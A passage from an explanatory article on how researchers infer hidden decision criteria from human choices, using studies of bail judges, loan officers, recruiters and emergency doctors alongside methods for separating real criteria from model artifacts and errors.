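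The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which online participants played the judge and chose which of two defendants to detain. Each defendant had an artificial face and a randomly assigned charge and criminal record, and the researchers randomly altered the faces to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to detain defendants with worse records, which suggests they took the task seriously. They were also more likely to detain those who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. The effect of grooming was as large as that of moving a defendant 4 percentile points in a ranking by risk of rearrest, and the effect of heavy-facedness was as large as that of moving one 6 points.

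Because the faces were random, they couldn't be proxies for a defendant's actual drug use or for an unseen police report. The experiment is good evidence that these changes in appearance can affect ordinary people's decisions when they have little other information. But the alterations may have changed something else about the faces too. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that the size of the effects may mean little, since the participants weren't judges and real hearings are very different.

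They consider grooming and heavy-facedness to be hypotheses worth testing and say that only a field experiment could settle whether they affect judges. One option is to change how well-groomed defendants look before their hearings. Another is to vary the size of the screen on which a judge sees a defendant who appears by video. (They tentatively attribute the effect of the face to judicial error, which is a separate question.)

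The main results held up on 19,009 cases that the researchers had set aside and didn't touch until a journal had accepted the paper. The face and the two new features were about as important in these cases as in the earlier analysis. This makes it unlikely that the researchers had tailored their models to chance patterns in the other data. But the cases came from the same county, and the researchers recommend that future work use other jurisdictions as well.

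### Other uses of altered images

Researchers can also use altered images to test a criterion that already has a name. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025), which cites the work on judges, describes how to add a smile to photographs of politicians while keeping everything else the same. It applies this method to three neutral photographs of Donald Trump so that the results don't depend on a single image. Here the researcher chooses the feature first and then measures its effect, which reverses the order of the mug-shot study.

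Goldwasser and Hooker use a dataset of image descriptions, instead of people, to name the features. Their method alters an image to change a model's prediction and calculates how much each description changes. Averaging these changes over many images shows which features matter most to the model's predictions. They demonstrated the method on handwritten digits and celebrity photographs. It is likely to be quicker than recruiting participants, but it can find only features already in the descriptions, so "heavy-faced" would have appeared only if someone had thought to include it. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggested that language models might eventually do the naming, and researchers have since automated this step for text.

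### Finding where a simple model fails

Even when every fact about a case has a name, a criterion may depend on a combination of facts that nobody has thought of. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for such combinations in the Moral Machine experiment, an online study that collected about 40 million decisions. Participants chose which of two groups a driverless car should kill when it could not avoid killing one of them. The groups were made up of 20 kinds of characters, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. The researchers used the 15 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. A simple description of these dilemmas yields more than 11,000 combinations of three features, too many to examine one by one.

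Agrawal and colleagues started with a readable model that gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values on each side of the road. It subtracts a penalty if the pedestrians are crossing illegally, and another if the car must swerve to save them. They wanted to find the dilemmas that this model got wrong and work out what it was missing.

Researchers can look for unnamed criteria in the largest differences between the model's predictions and the recorded decisions, but in a large dataset many of these differences are noise. Suppose people are evenly split on 10,000 dilemmas, with 100 answers to each. A model that correctly predicts 50 percent every time will typically be off by 5 points, and its largest error will be around 20 points, all because of chance.

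The problem can be written as an equation. Let $y$ be the recorded decision, $f$ the true tendency, $g$ the readable model's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Then:

$$\text{average of } (y-g)^2 = \text{average of } (f-g)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The researcher wants to know $f-g$ but sees only $y-g$. To estimate $f-g$, the researcher trains a neural network on the decisions and uses its predictions in place of $y$. The network averages over many similar dilemmas, so with enough data its predictions are closer to $f$ than the recorded decisions are. The researcher then looks for cases where the readable model and the network disagree. Agrawal and colleagues call this scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors that the readable model could have avoided.

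The table shows why this matters. It gives the percentage of people who would let the car kill the humans in two dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Recorded | Readable model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four humans or a dog and three cats | 99.4 | 11.5 | 16.8 |
| A human crossing illegally or an animal crossing legally | 30.1 | 69.9 | 27.2 |

The readable model's largest error against the records was on the dilemma with the four humans, where 99.4 percent of the 649 recorded answers were to kill the humans. The network's prediction agreed with the readable model's, and in 44 similar dilemmas only 11.3 to 25.5 percent of people chose to kill the humans. The researchers treat the 99.4 percent as noise, but chance could hardly produce such a figure from 649 independent answers. A recording fault or a batch of repeated answers seems more likely. Whatever the cause, comparing the model with the network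 kept the researchers from looking for a moral principle to explain why people would prefer cats and dogs to humans.

In the other dilemma, the car has to swerve to save a human who is crossing illegally. The readable model predicts that people will save the animal instead, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweigh the difference in value between a human and an animal. The network correctly predicts that most people will save the human. The researchers therefore added a rule that humans come before animals, whatever the traffic signal or the position of the car.

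After adding this rule and similar ones, such as one favouring the young over the old, the researchers found further errors. The model now overestimated how often people would save a criminal instead of an animal, so the researchers made an exception for criminals. After four rounds, the readable model predicted 76.8 percent of held-out decisions correctly, up from 75.6 percent and the same as the network. The overall improvement was small because the old model was already right about most dilemmas, but the new rules made predictions much more accurate for the ones it had got wrong.

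Unlike the mug-shot study, this one had no independent people to name the patterns. The researchers read through the errors and grouped them themselves, so they could have seen patterns that weren't there. To guard against this, they tested three of the patterns in new experiments and registered their predictions in advance. In one experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another man. They saved the criminal significantly less often in all 18 comparisons.

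Another experiment tested whether people excuse children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. The researchers predicted a difference in four comparisons and no difference in the other eight. They were right about three of the four and seven of the eight. The remaining experiment was about how people treat pedestrians when there is no crossing signal, and all eight predictions were correct.

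These experiments are a more direct test than the one with altered faces, because participants made the same kind of choice as in the original data. They confirm the patterns in people's choices, but not every explanation of them. Agrawal and colleagues think people exclude criminals from the protection they give other humans, but the experiment alone is equally consistent with people valuing criminals less. Better evidence for their explanation is that the model already had a separate value for criminals and still needed the exception to fit people's choices.

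### When a readable model is hard to find

In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) report similar progress with choices between gambles. In a 2021 study by Peterson and colleagues, a version of an existing psychological theory predicted these choices as well as an unrestricted neural network, but only after the researchers let people's dislike of losses and their treatment of probabilities vary with context.

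But people may not be able to turn an accurate model into a readable one. Reichman and colleagues give the example of someone who decides whether to buy a car by counting how many of certain features it has. This rule is easy to read because each feature either counts or doesn't. However, finding such a rule that fits the person's choices is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know no fast general method for doing it. If each feature can instead have any number as its weight, a computer can quickly find a model that fits well, but the model may no longer show which features count.

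This result concerns the hardest cases and applies as the number of features grows. With 20 features, there are only about a million possible sets, and a computer can easily check them all. With 100, there are far too many to check, and a researcher may have an accurate model of someone's decisions long before finding a simple rule that describes them.

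## Telling a real criterion from an artifact of the model

A short, readable rule can predict decisions well and still include a criterion that the decision-maker never applied. An artifact is an apparent criterion that comes from the data, the form of the model or the method of inspection rather than from the person. Many artifacts are proxies, features that predict decisions only because they correlate with something else the person responded to. The wrong form of equation can produce artifacts, as it did for the panel that scored grant proposals. Missing information, an unusual mix of cases, chance, and the way a researcher presents the cases can also produce them. Testing a model on held-out data catches only some of these artifacts.

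### Information the researcher doesn't have

Suppose a loan officer decides only on how reliable applicants seem at interview, an impression nobody records. The bank's files do contain each applicant's postcode, which the officer never sees. The researcher converts it into a number, the average income of the area, and this number has a correlation of 0.6 with reliability. In standard units, the officer's rating $J$ is simply reliability $R$, so a regression that has only postcode $P$ to work with gives it a weight of:

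$$b_P = \text{corr}(J,P) = \text{corr}(R,P) = 0.6$$

More data won't correct this. With 10,000 files, the estimate would almost certainly be within about 0.02 of 0.6, and the equation would predict new files as well as old ones. The weight is right as a prediction because applicants from richer areas do get higher ratings. But if an applicant moved to another postcode and came across the same way at interview, their rating would stay the same.

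If the officer gives a weight of $b$ to an unrecorded trait that has a correlation of $\rho$ with a recorded cue the officer ignores, a model with only that cue gives the cue a weight of $b\rho$. A weight of 0.1 could come from a trait with a weight of 0.5 and a correlation of only 0.2. An unrecorded trait can therefore account for a small weight much more easily than a large one.

Recording the missing trait helps only to the extent that the record is accurate. Suppose the bank starts to collect employers' references, which have a correlation of 0.8 with reliability and are related to postcode only through reliability. The reference gets a weight of 0.67, but postcode keeps a weight of 0.28. Adding postcode to an equation with the reference raises the variance explained from 64 to 70 percent, so a researcher who judged the equation only by variance explained would keep postcode.

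Researchers rarely have all the information the decision-maker had. Liu came unusually close in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), using records from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Liu had all 70 coded facts that the company's loan officers saw about each borrower (205 if every category counts separately). Borrowers paid nearly the same interest rate, so the officers mainly chose how much to lend. The officers could also look at photographs of the borrower and the premises, and phone the borrower, relatives or coworkers, which they did in about half of cases. Liu had no record of what they learned this way.

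Liu fitted a separate model to the loan sizes that each of 28 officers chose, using only the coded facts. The gap between the actual loan and the model's prediction represented uncoded information and noise. The company assigned borrowers to officers at random, so systematic differences between the officers' models should come from the officers and not from their borrowers.

To find out which facts mattered, Liu approximated each officer's model with a weighted sum, adding one fact at a time until no remaining fact was statistically significant. Between 25 and 56 of the 205 facts were enough to explain 83 to 92 percent of the variation in the fitted models' predictions, which means the models were close to linear. These percentages don't measure variation in the loans themselves, so the officers' actual decisions could still have depended heavily on the phone calls.

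The number of facts may be partly an artifact. When Liu applied the same procedure to a model of repayment, it selected 147 facts, and Liu concluded that officers used only a fraction of the useful information. But the study had about 34,000 loans in all and only about 1,200 per officer. A model fitted to fewer loans can detect fewer weak effects, so an officer's attention may seem limited only because the record is short. Liu could check this by fitting the repayment model to 1,200 loans and counting the selected facts again.

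The part of the officers' decisions that the coded facts didn't explain helped to predict repayment, so it wasn't just noise. Liu estimates that the company's profit rate would have been 14.0 percent if officers had used only the coded facts, compared with the actual 15.6 percent. The extra information most likely came from calls and photographs, but it could also have come from patterns in the coded facts that the officers noticed and the models missed.

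Officers also spent longer on borrowers whose accounts contained an alarming figure, 77 minutes on average compared with 68. For these borrowers the unexplained part of the decision varied more, and Liu infers that a bad figure prompts officers to find out more. If borrowers with falling cash flow also tend to give poor explanations over the phone, the model's weight on cash flow will include the officers' reaction to those explanations. The postcode problem can therefore arise even when the researcher has every coded fact.

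### What a hiring model learns from

Hiring adds another complication because recruiters are only one of several influences on who gets a job. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a large American company's hiring for jobs such as consulting and data science. According to a 2024 version of the paper, the data covered 88,666 applications, and recruiters rejected about 95 percent of them without meeting the applicant. The researchers built a model to estimate how likely the recruiters were to interview each applicant.

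The researchers had nearly all the information that the recruiters had, but in a coarser form. For example, they coded the rank of an applicant's university, while recruiters saw whether it was Wisconsin or Michigan. If recruiters favored Michigan, that preference would appear in the model as weight on whatever coded facts Michigan graduates had in common. Adding finer detail did not improve the model's AUC, which is some reassurance. The researchers also included features of the job search itself. Without these, a degree in statistics might get a large weight only because the company was hiring more data scientists in a year when many statisticians applied.

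The criteria a hiring model can reveal depend on the outcome it predicts. A model that predicts who gets an interview, fitted to all applicants, captures the recruiters' criteria. A model that predicts which interviewees get hired reflects the interviewers' criteria and also the applicants' choices, because applicants can turn down an offer. Some companies instead predict who gets hired among all applicants, counting everyone without an interview as a failure, which mixes the recruiters' criteria with those of the interviewers and applicants.

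A model of hires can be misleading about recruiters' criteria, because hires also depend on what happens after the recruiters decide whom to interview. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of this company's applicants and under 5 percent of its hires. But they made up 9.4 percent of the people interviewed in the later part of the period, so more than half of the drop seems to have come after the recruiters' decisions. Someone using a model of hires to study the recruiters would wrongly attribute the whole drop to them.

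The best-known case of a flawed hiring model is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. According to Li and colleagues, it penalized résumés that contained the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team". The penalty could reflect the recruiters' criteria, the pool of applicants or both, depending on how the tool learned.

The makeup of the applicant pool alone could produce such a penalty. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, women were 33 percent of applicants and 34 percent of hires, so they were hired at about the same rate as men. But a program that scored résumés by their resemblance to those of past hires might well penalize the phrase "women's crew team" because it rarely appeared in them. A program that compared hires with rejected applicants would not penalize the phrase just for being rare. If it penalized the phrase anyway, either someone involved in hiring was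 counting it against applicants, or the women who mentioned such teams differed from other applicants in some way that the data left out.

Applicants' own choices can also hide a criterion. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, simulate hiring data that contain both discrimination by recruiters and self-censorship by applicants. Suppose women apply only when exceptionally well qualified, and recruiters hold them to a higher standard. Men and women may then get interviews at the same rate, so a model without a good measure of qualifications will give gender a weight near zero.

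A tool trained on recruiters' biased decisions may be more or less biased than the recruiters were. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) argues that such a tool can remove recruiters' biases if their decisions are noisy enough. The noise works like an accidental experiment, giving some applicants whom recruiters would usually reject a chance to show what they can do. If recruiters are consistent, the tool will repeat their biases or make them worse.

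A recruiter's choices also depend on which candidates they see. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes recruiters at the recruitment company Jobindex, who search a database of over 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a program has first shown them a list of recommended candidates. If a model compares the people they chose with the whole database, the program's preferences will look like the recruiters' own. It would be better to compare the chosen candidates with those the same recruiter saw but didn't choose.

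### Equally good models, different explanations

Even with complete records, two models can be almost equally accurate and point to different criteria. Suppose an officer means to approve homeowners and refuse tenants, but randomly does the opposite 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that 95 percent of the bank's applicants are either homeowners over 40 or tenants aged 40 or under. A model that uses only home ownership will predict about 70 percent of the officer's decisions correctly, and one that uses only age will predict about 68 percent.

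On 200 held-out files, the two models will disagree on roughly ten. The home-ownership model will be right on seven of those ten on average, but about 15 percent of the time it will do no better than the age model by chance. Whether the officer appears to discriminate by age therefore depends on roughly ten files. The researcher needs many more decisions about young homeowners and older tenants, and may have to invent files for the officer to decide.

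The two models of P4's choices between kidney patients, which were also almost equally accurate, posed the same problem.

Chance can also produce a striking criterion when a model has thousands of features to choose from. *Hiring as Exploration* mentions an audit of a résumé-screening model in which the two features that counted most in an applicant's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Suppose a company hires one applicant in ten, and 1,000 first names each belong to exactly three applicants. On average, one name will have all three of its owners hired by luck alone.

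Lacrosse is a more plausible criterion than the name Jared. Playing it may be a proxy for a wealthy background, or recruiters may actually like the sport. Li and colleagues cite a 2012 study of elite firms by Rivera, in which one recruiter said, "Anyone who plays squash I love". Researchers can test either criterion by checking whether it still predicts decisions about new applicants.

Researchers can also disagree about what a single model relies on, because different feature-attribution methods can divide the same prediction differently among the features of a case. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant 10 points for having a job or a guarantor, with no extra credit for having both, and 4 points for having savings. An applicant with all three scores 14. One method removes each feature in turn and records how far the score falls. It gives 0 points each to the job and the guarantor, and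 4 to savings. Another method, the Shapley value, adds the features in every possible order and averages what each contributes. It gives 5 points each to the job and the guarantor, and 4 to savings.

| Fact | Fall in score if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 0 | 5 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 5 |
| Savings | 4 | 4 |

Savings rank first by one method and last by the other, and both calculations are correct. Removing facts shows how much this applicant depended on each one, while the Shapley value divides credit for the total among them. The bank could not learn from either column alone that a job matters a great deal to applicants who have no guarantor. A researcher who reports only an attribution score should at least say which method produced it, and preferably check the claim by changing the facts in several files.

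Predicting new choices doesn't always settle which set of weights is better. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates*, Slaughter, Richard and Martin (2006) asked some participants to state how much weight they gave to each of 14 features of a job, and fitted weights to other participants' judgments. Three weeks later, participants chose among hypothetical job offers. The stated weights predicted these choices better if the researchers assumed that a job's strengths could make up for its weaknesses, and the fitted weights did better if they assumed that strengths could not. Testing only one of these assumptions would have made one set of weights look clearly better.

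### Written cases and real ones

Invented cases avoid many of these problems, but people may decide differently about a written file than about a real patient or defendant.

In work published in 1983, the rheumatologist John Kirwan tested whether doctors judge written cases the same way they judge real patients. Rheumatologists judged real patients and then written versions of the same patients, and the two sets of judgments were highly consistent, according to Brunswik Society's *Clinical Judgement Analysis* (2002), a report on a conference in Leeds. This is a good design because only the form of the case changes. Still, Kirwan emphasized that researchers must check each new set of written cases separately. A written case may convey much of what matters about arthritis but might not do the same for a patient's distress.

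A set of written cases can be unlike any doctor's practice even if each case is realistic. Ylva Skånér told the conference about cases based on real patients with confirmed or suspected heart failure. The patients came from particular clinics, so they did not necessarily resemble those that any one doctor saw. In their study of chest pain, Forrest and colleagues deliberately departed from practice by spreading patients' ages evenly from middle to old age and making age independent of everything else. That is the right way to isolate the effect of age, but it doesn't show how often age changes the decision in a clinic where most patients are elderly.

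Unfamiliar cases might change how people decide. Peter Juslin described experiments in which people learned to tell dangerous bugs from harmless ones. The more the test resembled the training, the more people relied on remembered examples instead of rules. An experienced doctor who usually decides by recalling similar patients might therefore use textbook rules when an invented case resembles no patient they remember. The fitted weights would then reflect those rules instead of how the doctor usually decides.

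Research on bail in England has used both hypothetical files, in Dhami and Ayton's study, and real hearings, in Dhami's later one. In court, the prosecution tends to oppose bail when the offence is serious, so a judge can follow the prosecution's request and seldom reach an odd result. In hypothetical files, a researcher can make the prosecution oppose bail as often for minor offences as for serious ones, and the same judge might then weigh the offence much more carefully.

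The two bail studies can't show whether this happens, since they also differed in their judges, cases and models. Kirwan's design could, by having a researcher write up the hearings, wait a few months and give the write-ups to the judges who had decided those cases. If the prosecution's request carried much less weight in the write-ups than in court, the hypothetical files would be a poor guide to what judges do in court, though perhaps a good guide to what they think they should do.

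Comparisons of real and hypothetical decisions are hard to fund. According to the Brunswik Society, the chest-pain researchers and a team studying psychiatric nurses both applied for money to study both kinds of decision, but got it only for the hypothetical ones.

### Five checks, in order

A researcher who suspects that someone applies a criterion can run five checks, starting with the easiest. A criterion that fails an early check may not be worth an experiment.

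1. Could the person see the feature? The researcher needs to know what was on the screen or in the room, not just what is in the database. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender from its recruiters. If a model of their choices gave gender a weight, they could not have read it off the file, but they might have guessed it. In an interview with Emory Business, *Should we permit AI to determine gender and race from resumes* (2024), a researcher explains that removing names from résumés does very little, because so many other details act as proxies for gender. The next step would be to find out which of those details the recruiters saw.

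2. Do repeated cases get the same answer? If a person often reverses their decisions, the researcher needs more of them before trusting any weight. Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025), in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, show what can go wrong without repeats. They had 277 recruiters in Ecuador choose between two similar candidates for each of ten jobs, then scored the recruiters by how far their choices agreed with those typical of AI systems. The spread of scores was best matched by a mixture that gave a weight of 0.891 to agents choosing at random and the rest to AI agents. This looks like almost pure noise. But a recruiter with firm preferences that the AI systems didn't share could get the same score as one who tossed a coin. Each recruiter judged only one pair per job, so the scores can't separate the two. Showing some pairs twice would have helped.

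3. Does the feature survive refitting? The researcher draws a new sample from the recorded decisions, allowing repeats, fits the model again, and does this several hundred times. It is also worth trying other kinds of model that predict about as well. A criterion that keeps changing sign, or that often gives way to an overlapping cue, isn't ready to report. This check should expose many flukes like the name Jared, especially if the researcher also has new decisions to test. It won't expose the postcode, which would get a weight of about 0.6 every time.

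4. Does the method recover a rule planted in simulated data? The researcher keeps the real files but replaces the decisions with ones made by a known rule, adding as much noise as the repeated cases revealed. The whole procedure should then find the criteria in the rule and no others. It is particularly useful to plant a rule that ignores the suspected feature. If the method reports the feature anyway, its appearance in the real data means little. The researcher can also plant a rule that depends on an unrecorded trait, as in the postcode example, to see how closely the trait would have to follow the suspected feature to produce the weight found in the real data. Wang and colleagues' simulated hiring records serve a related purpose, since the researchers know exactly what discrimination they put in.

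5. Does changing the feature alone change decisions? This is the most direct test of the causal claim, and the randomly altered mug shots are one example. Abril and colleagues' recruiters also chose between candidates who were roughly matched on education, experience and age, with gender, Venezuelan origin or sexual orientation assigned at random. Labour economists have long studied recruiters with experiments of this kind, and *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) adapts the design to estimate how much each part of a candidate's profile affects a language model's ratings.

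The fifth check requires many decisions. If a feature raises an officer's approval rate from 45 to 55 percent, a researcher would need nearly 400 files with the feature and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Researchers can usually use fewer files if they ask for ratings on a scale instead of yes-or-no answers, or if they show the same officer both versions of a file with enough time in between. For small effects, though, a researcher may be able to test only a group of officers as a whole, not each officer individually.

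Showing that a feature affects a decision may not fully identify the criterion. If adding a two-year gap in employment makes a recruiter reject a résumé, the recruiter may be worried about illness, prison or outdated skills. To find out, the researcher can also vary the explanation given for the gap. If the effect disappears when the résumé says the applicant spent those two years raising a child, the recruiter was responding to what the gap seemed to imply, and "no gaps in employment" would be the wrong name for the criterion.

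## Telling a criterion from a mistake

A recruiter may consistently reject applicants with gaps in their employment even if gaps are unrelated to how well people work. An experiment that adds a gap to a résumé could confirm that she applies this criterion, but not that it helps her hire good staff. To check whether it does, a researcher can fit one model to the decisions and another to the outcomes, using the same cues, and compare the weights the models give each cue. A simple version of this comparison in Werner's study showed that psychiatrists wrongly took suspiciousness as a sign of violence.

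### Two models of the same loans

Suppose a bank records whether each applicant has missed a loan payment and whether they have changed jobs often. The table shows how often one loan officer refuses each kind of applicant, and how many of those she approves go on to default.

| Applicant | Refused | Defaults among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 4% |
| Frequent job changes only | 40% | 5% |
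| Missed payment only | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 55% | 26% |

A weighted sum fits each column exactly. Job changes add 30 percentage points to the chance of refusal and a missed payment adds 15. But job changes add only 1 point to the chance of default, while a missed payment adds 21. (Comparing the 30 with the 1 would prove little, because refusals and defaults are different things. What matters is that the two models rank the cues in opposite orders.)

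The officer could apparently do better without making fewer loans. If she approved 100 more people who had only changed jobs often, and refused 100 more who had only missed a payment, the bank could expect 20 fewer defaults. But to conclude that she gives job changes too much weight by mistake, a researcher needs four premises:

1. Her decisions depend on job changes themselves, and not on something that goes with them.
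2. The applicants she refused would have defaulted about as often as similar applicants she approved.
3. She wants to avoid defaults, and job changes matter to her only as a sign of one.
4. She has no duty to disregard the prediction, such as a rule that people with equal incomes must get equal treatment.

If all four are true, she would serve her own aims better by giving job changes less weight. If only the first is false, she is still lending to the wrong people, but her mistake comes from something other than job changes. If the third is false, she may know that job changes hardly affect repayment and endorse the criterion anyway.

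The comparison also has to cover many loans, because a sensible loan can go bad by chance. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes are a fair measure of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has good incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A large sample reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make up for missing information. An officer who never hears which of her loans went bad may be wrong about job changes even if she reasoned well.

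### Bail in New York

Bail suits this kind of comparison because the law gives judges a narrow aim. In New York, they should consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear. (The researchers call this "crime" for convenience, so their main figures for New York refer to missed court dates.)

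The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, using age, the current charge and the criminal record. Judges released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3 percent of the high-risk defendants they released missed a court date.

A judge might release such people knowingly, because she thinks jail is too harsh a way to make sure someone comes to court. To test this, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. If strict judges simply tolerate less risk, the extra people they detain should be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release.

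The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. These stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent, whereas detaining the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 percent.

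This comparison avoids the problem of selective labels, which arises when a decision determines whose outcomes anyone can see. For example, nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have come to court. The researchers started with people whom lenient judges had released, and asked only what would have happened if more of them had been in jail. They had to assume that lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting risks missing from the files. A model trained only on the lenient judges' cases also predicted the right failure rates for defendants released by stricter judges, which supports this assumption.

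A full replacement of the judges' ranking would also release some people whom judges had detained. To simulate this, the researchers assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. On this assumption, ranking everyone by predicted risk would cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent with no more jailing, or cut jailing by 41.9 percent with no more missed dates. (The 2017 working paper gives 24.8 and 42.0 percent in its abstract.)

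These figures are less certain than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who see gang tattoos that the data omit, and detain every young defendant who has one. The simulation would underestimate the danger of releasing these defendants, because its estimate would be based on young people without tattoos. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. The simulation still kept 58 percent of the reduction in missed dates and 44 percent of the reduction in jailing. Both sets of results depend on judges following every recommendation, which they might not do.

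### When a judge departs from her own pattern

The researchers then trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the same facts, without any information about who came to court. They used it to choose extra detainees from among the people whom lenient judges had released. With the same increase in detention as the second group of judges, it would have cut missed court dates by 13.4 percent, compared with the judges' 9.9 percent.

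Goldberg's models of clinicians had similarly outperformed the clinicians. Averaging across many judges could have explained the bail result, so Kleinberg and colleagues also built separate models of judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the actual judges.

A judge sees things that the model has no data on, such as how the defendant behaves in court. If judges used this information well, the model should have done worse than they did, but it didn't. The researchers conclude that judges treat noise as signal, and suggest that a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance may sway decisions.

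Plain inconsistency also fits the evidence. A judge who always detains people who avoid eye contact has a tacit criterion, though perhaps a useless one, while a judge who is harsher when tired has no extra criterion. Both would do worse than a model of their usual decisions, and we could tell them apart only with repeated cases or a record of what happened in court. The grooming and heavy-facedness that Ludwig and Mullainathan found in mug shots might be tacit criteria that are useless.

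### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Emergency doctors face a similar decision when a patient might have a blocked artery in the heart. They can order a stress test, which checks how the heart works under strain, or a catheterization, in which a cardiologist looks inside the arteries. Both are expensive, and catheterization carries a small risk of stroke or kidney failure, but a missed blockage can kill the patient.

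Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested patients for a blockage in 2.9 percent of visits, and 14.6 percent of those tested were then treated for one. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived.

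On average, testing looked worthwhile, at about $90,000 for each year of life gained, but much of it was wasteful. For the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained, and 62 percent of all tests exceeded a common limit of $150,000. Because doctors had ordered these tests, the researchers could see directly from the results that the tests seldom found anything.

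Untested patients were harder to assess because they had no test results. Doctors tested only 38 percent of patients in the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons not to test the others. They could see the patient and often had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the main model lacked. When the researchers added ECGs for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of these patients. The original model had therefore overestimated their risk, and assuming that untested patients were like tested ones would have been a serious error.

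Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted how many untested patients died, had a dangerous heart rhythm, or received a late diagnosis of heart damage or a blockage within the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2 percent. The rate was 1.1 percent among all untested patients, but 15.6 percent in the small group with the highest predicted risk.

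Doctors might have recognized the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment. In that case, they should at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and would still have helped them choose drugs. The researchers therefore looked at high-risk patients who had received neither a test for blockage nor an ECG. Of these, 4.3 percent had an adverse event, more than twice the guideline threshold.

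The best evidence that testing would have helped comes from differences between shifts. Some teams tested more than others, and a patient's arrival time largely determined which team they saw. Among the fifth of patients at highest risk of a blockage, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Testing made no significant difference to patients on average. Teams might have differed in other ways that affected survival, but better care in general should also have helped patients at lower risk.

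### Chest pain counts for too much

To find out what misled the doctors, the researchers built risk models ranging from very simple to very complex. All the models learned from the same test results, which avoids the problem of unequal data in Liu's study of loan officers. A model with 224 variables best predicted the test results, but one with 49 best predicted whom doctors tested.

Doctors weighted most of the 49 variables roughly in line with their importance, but chest pain was a clear exception. Patients who complained of it were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms in general, and somewhat too much to demographic facts such as age. They gave too little weight to earlier laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood pressure.

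The excess weight was mainly on symptoms typical of a blockage. The researchers called a symptom representative if it was more common in patients with a blockage than in those without one. Chest pain and shortness of breath qualified, while nausea and dizziness did not. Patients with the most risk from representative symptoms were 16.2 points more likely to get a test than expected from their overall risk. A patient with ordinary symptoms would have to move from the middle of the risk ranking to the top 2 percent to get the same increase.

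Chest pain might have been a proxy for something the doctor noticed, such as the way a patient described the pain. If this information had been valuable, patients whose risk came mostly from symptoms would have tested positive more often than the model predicted, and they didn't. Mullainathan and Obermeyer still call their account of the doctors' psychology only suggestive.

Unlike suspiciousness in Werner's study, chest pain is a sign of the outcome. Any doctor would endorse it as a reason to test, and their mistake is only in how much weight they give it. Telling doctors to test less would not correct this mistake, because the shifts that tested least cut testing of the highest-risk patients from 32.3 to 5.8 percent along with unnecessary tests.

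Newer diagnostic models face the same problem of missing results. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that detect heart attacks from ECGs, and notes that doctors decide whom to test using both the ECG and clinical information the model never receives. A model trained and checked only on tested patients may therefore perform differently on untested ones.

### Aims that the outcome leaves out

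A judge who releases a risky defendant may be considering the defendant's job or children. If we assess the decision using only a model's predictions of missed court dates, it would look like an error. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, and it is the main reason they studied bail instead of sentencing. When judges sentence someone, they also consider punishment, deterrence and remorse, so better predictions of reoffending would not show that their sentences were wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, likewise warns against treating such decisions as predictions.

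Some of the other aims judges might have can be measured. New York judges might quietly care about violence as well as missed court dates, but detaining people based on their predicted risk of missing court would also have reduced arrests for violent crime by 15 percent. Judges might also worry about racial disparities, but when the researchers prevented their model from detaining more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all its advantage over them.

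Kleinberg and colleagues used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia to look for aims that nobody had measured. Half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing their aims well would have ignored the guidelines.

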